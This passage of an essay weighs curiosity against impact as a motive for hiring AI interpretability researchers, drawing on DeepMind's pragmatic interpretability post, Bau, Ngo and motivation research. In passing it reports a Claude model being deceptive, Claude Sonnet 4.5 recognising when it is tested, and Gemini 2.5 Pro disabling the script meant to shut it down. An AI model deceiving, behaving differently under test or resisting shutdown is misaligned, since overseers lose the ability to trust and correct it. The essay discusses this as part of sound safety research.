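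The two men disagree about how much Olah's work helps, so his career can't settle whom to hire. People who think alignment depends on a deep understanding of neural networks will want researchers who would study them for years unprompted, while those who think the hard part is something else will worry that researchers fascinated by networks will never get to it.

A team also has to find out what motivates an applicant. The commenter who defined alignment research by its purpose pointed out that people usually just state their motives. That is truer on a forum than in a job interview, where applicants know which answer the team wants. Fascination may be harder to fake, because an interviewer can show an applicant a strange result and notice what she asks about it. This is a guess, but a team could check it by comparing its interview notes with how people work two years later. Sauermann and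 Cohen's study of industrial scientists suggests that few applicants will be as one-sided as the two in the argument.

### Glassmakers and astronomers

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now pick problems that matter for AGI going well and that suit their skills. They want their work to have an impact within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would have an impact in two to five, in case AGI comes that soon.

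The team say that people are often significantly more productive on work they find exciting, and that some useful projects, such as working out why the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5 is deceptive, also satisfy a taste for scientific beauty. But they expect the field to do more curiosity-driven science than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. They want some people to continue with it, but disagree among themselves about how high a priority it should be.

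Their own experience has made them wary of exploring without an aim. When they searched through training records of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, they were much less productive until they had a question in mind, such as whether the model behaved in weird ways. They found that it did, and in one record it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading." This is an impression from a single project, and practice may explain some of the improvement.

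Bau answered with a story about glass. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano, Venice, could make glass clear enough for lenses, and they were selling spectacles. Bau would be nearly blind without his own, and he says spectacles effectively doubled the working lives of people who need them. He compares the spectacle trade to pragmatic interpretability and objects to neither. But in 1609 Murano glass also went into Galileo's telescope, which showed him the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if they have no practical reason to.

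Bau's laboratory also has practical aims. Its members try to detect when an AI system's statements differ from its internal representations, and look for ways to help people learn from AI. Bau considers helping people learn the most important aim, ahead of the pure science he was defending. He also conceded to a reader that some questions matter more than others.

Bau's argument is about which questions deserve an answer. He doesn't claim that curious researchers work harder or last longer. His example of Galileo also depends heavily on the work of pragmatists, since Galileo's lenses came from glass that Murano's artisans had already perfected. Bau's remaining disagreement with Nanda's team is fairly narrow. They want a researcher to show within weeks that a finding can be used for something, while Bau would let her continue with a deep question that may never have a use.

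Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic leave more room for exploration than the DeepMind team do. They take an interesting question, try whatever occurs to them until they understand it, and use an objective test mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team present the Anthropic team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned to recognise tests, as a model of focused research, but it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The DeepMind team think this freedom works for Lindsey's group because they have excellent taste and are among the first to examine each new model, when there is plenty to find. The DeepMind team doubt that many of their own readers are in the same position.

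Ngo criticised the reasoning behind the pragmatic approach in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He expects that people who ask how each project will have an impact will miss important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and to imagine "the sense of scarcity and tension" if the two had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

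His point about prediction would hold even if researchers were calm. The point about scarcity is psychological, and theories of motivation make conflicting predictions about it. Temporal motivation theory predicts that a ten-year horizon will help, because people work harder when the payoff is nearer. Self-determination theory predicts harm if the researcher experiences the horizon as pressure, and Amabile's experiments on evaluation give some reason to think that tense people are less inventive. The DeepMind team might answer that they didn't choose the horizon, since they don't control when AGI arrives.

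Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, because Ngo was talking about the greatest breakthroughs and Shah about progress as a whole. They also disagree about whether we can rely on incremental work to make AI safer, and evidence about motivation can't settle that.

### The pull of easy problems

Alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that the field drifts toward easy problems. If he is right, interest may be one cause, because people tend to become interested in whatever they can make progress on. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a rocket interpretability analogy* thinks interpretability is popular because researchers can "actually get traction" there and do well-defined projects. One of Bau's readers made a similar point about Galileo, who looked at Jupiter when he could expect a definite answer instead of speculation.

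Self-determination theory predicts that people come to enjoy what they feel competent at. A newcomer who spends a month on a hopeless problem and a month on a manageable one will probably find the manageable one more interesting. She may then sincerely tell her mentor that she chose it because it fascinates her. If interest partly reflects how easy a problem is, a mentor who relies on it will unintentionally steer people toward easy ones.

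Status could have a similar effect. Commenting on the DeepMind team's change of course, a long-standing critic of interpretability blamed the years of enthusiasm for it partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Many readers disagreed. The claim is hard to test, because interest that a researcher picks up from someone she admires feels just as strong as interest she develops alone.

Interest can also bias the choice of method, and the DeepMind team admit they like fancy techniques. When they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, they started by reading the model's written reasoning. The model was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to its instructions that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. A researcher eager to study the network's internals could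 have spent months on the same question.

Another commenter objected that curiosity helped to create the danger from AI, because curious people drove most of the field's progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. Ngo replied that the field had paused its early effort to understand cognition, and that AI advanced through massive scaling aimed at measurable results. But according to his own 2024 essay, the techniques that let people inspect a network can also help them get more capable behaviour out of it. The researcher he would hire gives alignment little thought, so she is the least likely to ask whether her discovery will mostly help people inspect networks or make them more capable.

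Researchers who care about impact can also drift toward projects they can finish and measure. The DeepMind team test their ideas on today's models, so they usually put off problems that those models can't represent well. For example, they consider it extremely important to detect deception in future models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but they find this hard to study productively before they know what those models will look like. One reader recommended looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because if they are there you will find them sooner. That is good advice as long as somebody eventually works on the problems that today's models can't represent well.

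### Concern without curiosity

Advocates of hiring for interest reply that people who care about AI risk but not about the subject do shallow work. Ngo complains that most of the field has stopped trying to solve alignment and in effect produces persuasive material for politicians, including evaluations of dangerous abilities and alarming demonstrations. He suspects that this comes partly from the habit of asking what will have the most impact. But persuading a government to act may be what someone worried about AI risk should do, and this work looks shallow only to someone who expects a scientific solution.

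Research on why language models make up facts shows how interest might lead to greater depth. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying the problem with sparse autoencoders when they stumbled on patterns that seemed to switch on only for people and things the model had learned facts about. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could get the model to invent an answer where it would otherwise have declined to give one, or to answer "I don't know" to a simple question. A researcher who only wanted fewer errors might have changed the training data and stopped once the error rate fell.

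The DeepMind team, which supervised the project, now thinks it mattered more as evidence that the method can turn up unexpected things than for its findings about made-up facts. So the deeper explanation was not clearly the more useful result.

The best evidence for the reply is Grant and Berry's finding that the wish to help did little for creativity without interest, but they studied security officers and water-plant workers, whose work is very different from research. The risk of shallow work is probably greatest on problems that nobody yet knows how to state, because the researcher has to keep thinking with no solution in sight.

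### Ways to combine the motives

Nanda's team aims to limit exploration to two weeks and wants researchers to stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. A researcher who wants to continue without a test for her ideas can extend the time once, with a new limit. The team also suggests talking to someone outside the project when the time runs out.

This fits Fishbach and Choi's experiments, because she can forget the purpose of the work for most of the two weeks. The team base the rule on experience and do not compare it with other rules. Its usefulness depends on how soon researchers can tell that an idea is good, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

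Suppose one idea in ten is good and eight weeks is always enough to recognise a good one. In a 48-week year, a researcher who gives every idea eight weeks can try six and expect to recognise 0.6 good ones. With a two-week limit, she can try 24. If half of the good ideas show promise within two weeks, she can expect to recognise 1.2. If only one in five does, she can expect to recognise about 0.5. The two limits give the same result if a quarter of good ideas show promise within two weeks.

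This counts all good ideas equally. If the slow ones are also the deepest, the limit will favour the easy problems that Wentworth worries about. A strict two-week rule might have ended Lu's project on the chatbot's character. The DeepMind team accept that strict time limits might prevent some breakthroughs, but they think many researchers persist too long on unproductive ideas, and they allow longer limits where experiments are slow.

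A team could instead protect a share of everyone's time, such as one day a week, for work that people choose themselves. Self-determination theory supports this because people would have some autonomy even if someone else picked their main project. The Howard Hughes comparison is the closest thing to a test of this idea, but it doesn't show whether one free day a week would help a beginner. The day might also stop feeling free if a supervisor asks what came of it, just as dancing stopped refreshing Alterman once he did it to work better.

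Mentors can also let a researcher choose the most interesting of several important problems. The DeepMind team similarly advise people to start exploring in an area that would matter under many views of the risk. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom they mentored, started with models trained to reason at length, and compared one with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The ordinary model could also do this reasonably well once someone had written "Wait" for it. So Venhoff and Arcuschin let the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

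This arrangement has better support than the others, from Grant and Berry's experiment with the band and Woolley et al.'s work on resolutions. Neither studied researchers or offered participants a shortlist. A mentoring programme could run a closer test by having mentors list several problems for each newcomer, then giving half of the newcomers their favourite and the other half a random problem from their list. Judges who didn't know how each problem was assigned could compare the work a year later.

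The order of the steps matters. A newcomer who starts from importance and then picks what she likes chooses among problems that somebody has already examined. If she starts from what she likes and then looks for a reason it matters, she will probably find one, because a clever person can connect almost any question about neural networks to safety. The DeepMind team guard against this by asking afterwards for a test showing that the finding can predict or change a model's behaviour.

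The team often recommend that people new to research choose a provisional test, explore for a few days and then reconsider the test. They think pure exploration takes more judgement than most beginners have. Someone whose explorations repeatedly lead nowhere should switch to focused projects for a while to build her skills. This may also help her persist, since feeling competent supports interest.

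Finally, a team can split the roles, with one person focusing on what matters and another following up odd results. Such a team could hire both candidates in Ngo's example. The field already splits roles this way to some extent, since Marks's practical work draws on research by people who weren't aiming to be useful. The DeepMind team's advice to consult an outsider is a small version of the same split.

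The studies of employees give less support than they seem to for pairing a curious researcher with one motivated by impact, because Grant and Berry found the two motives working together in the same person. Two people can reproduce that only if they talk often and the curious one accepts the other's judgement. If she experiences that judgement as control, Deci and Ryan would expect her to lose interest. A team could test this by pairing people on some projects, leaving others to work alone, and asking after a few months whether the curious member of each pair still enjoyed the work.
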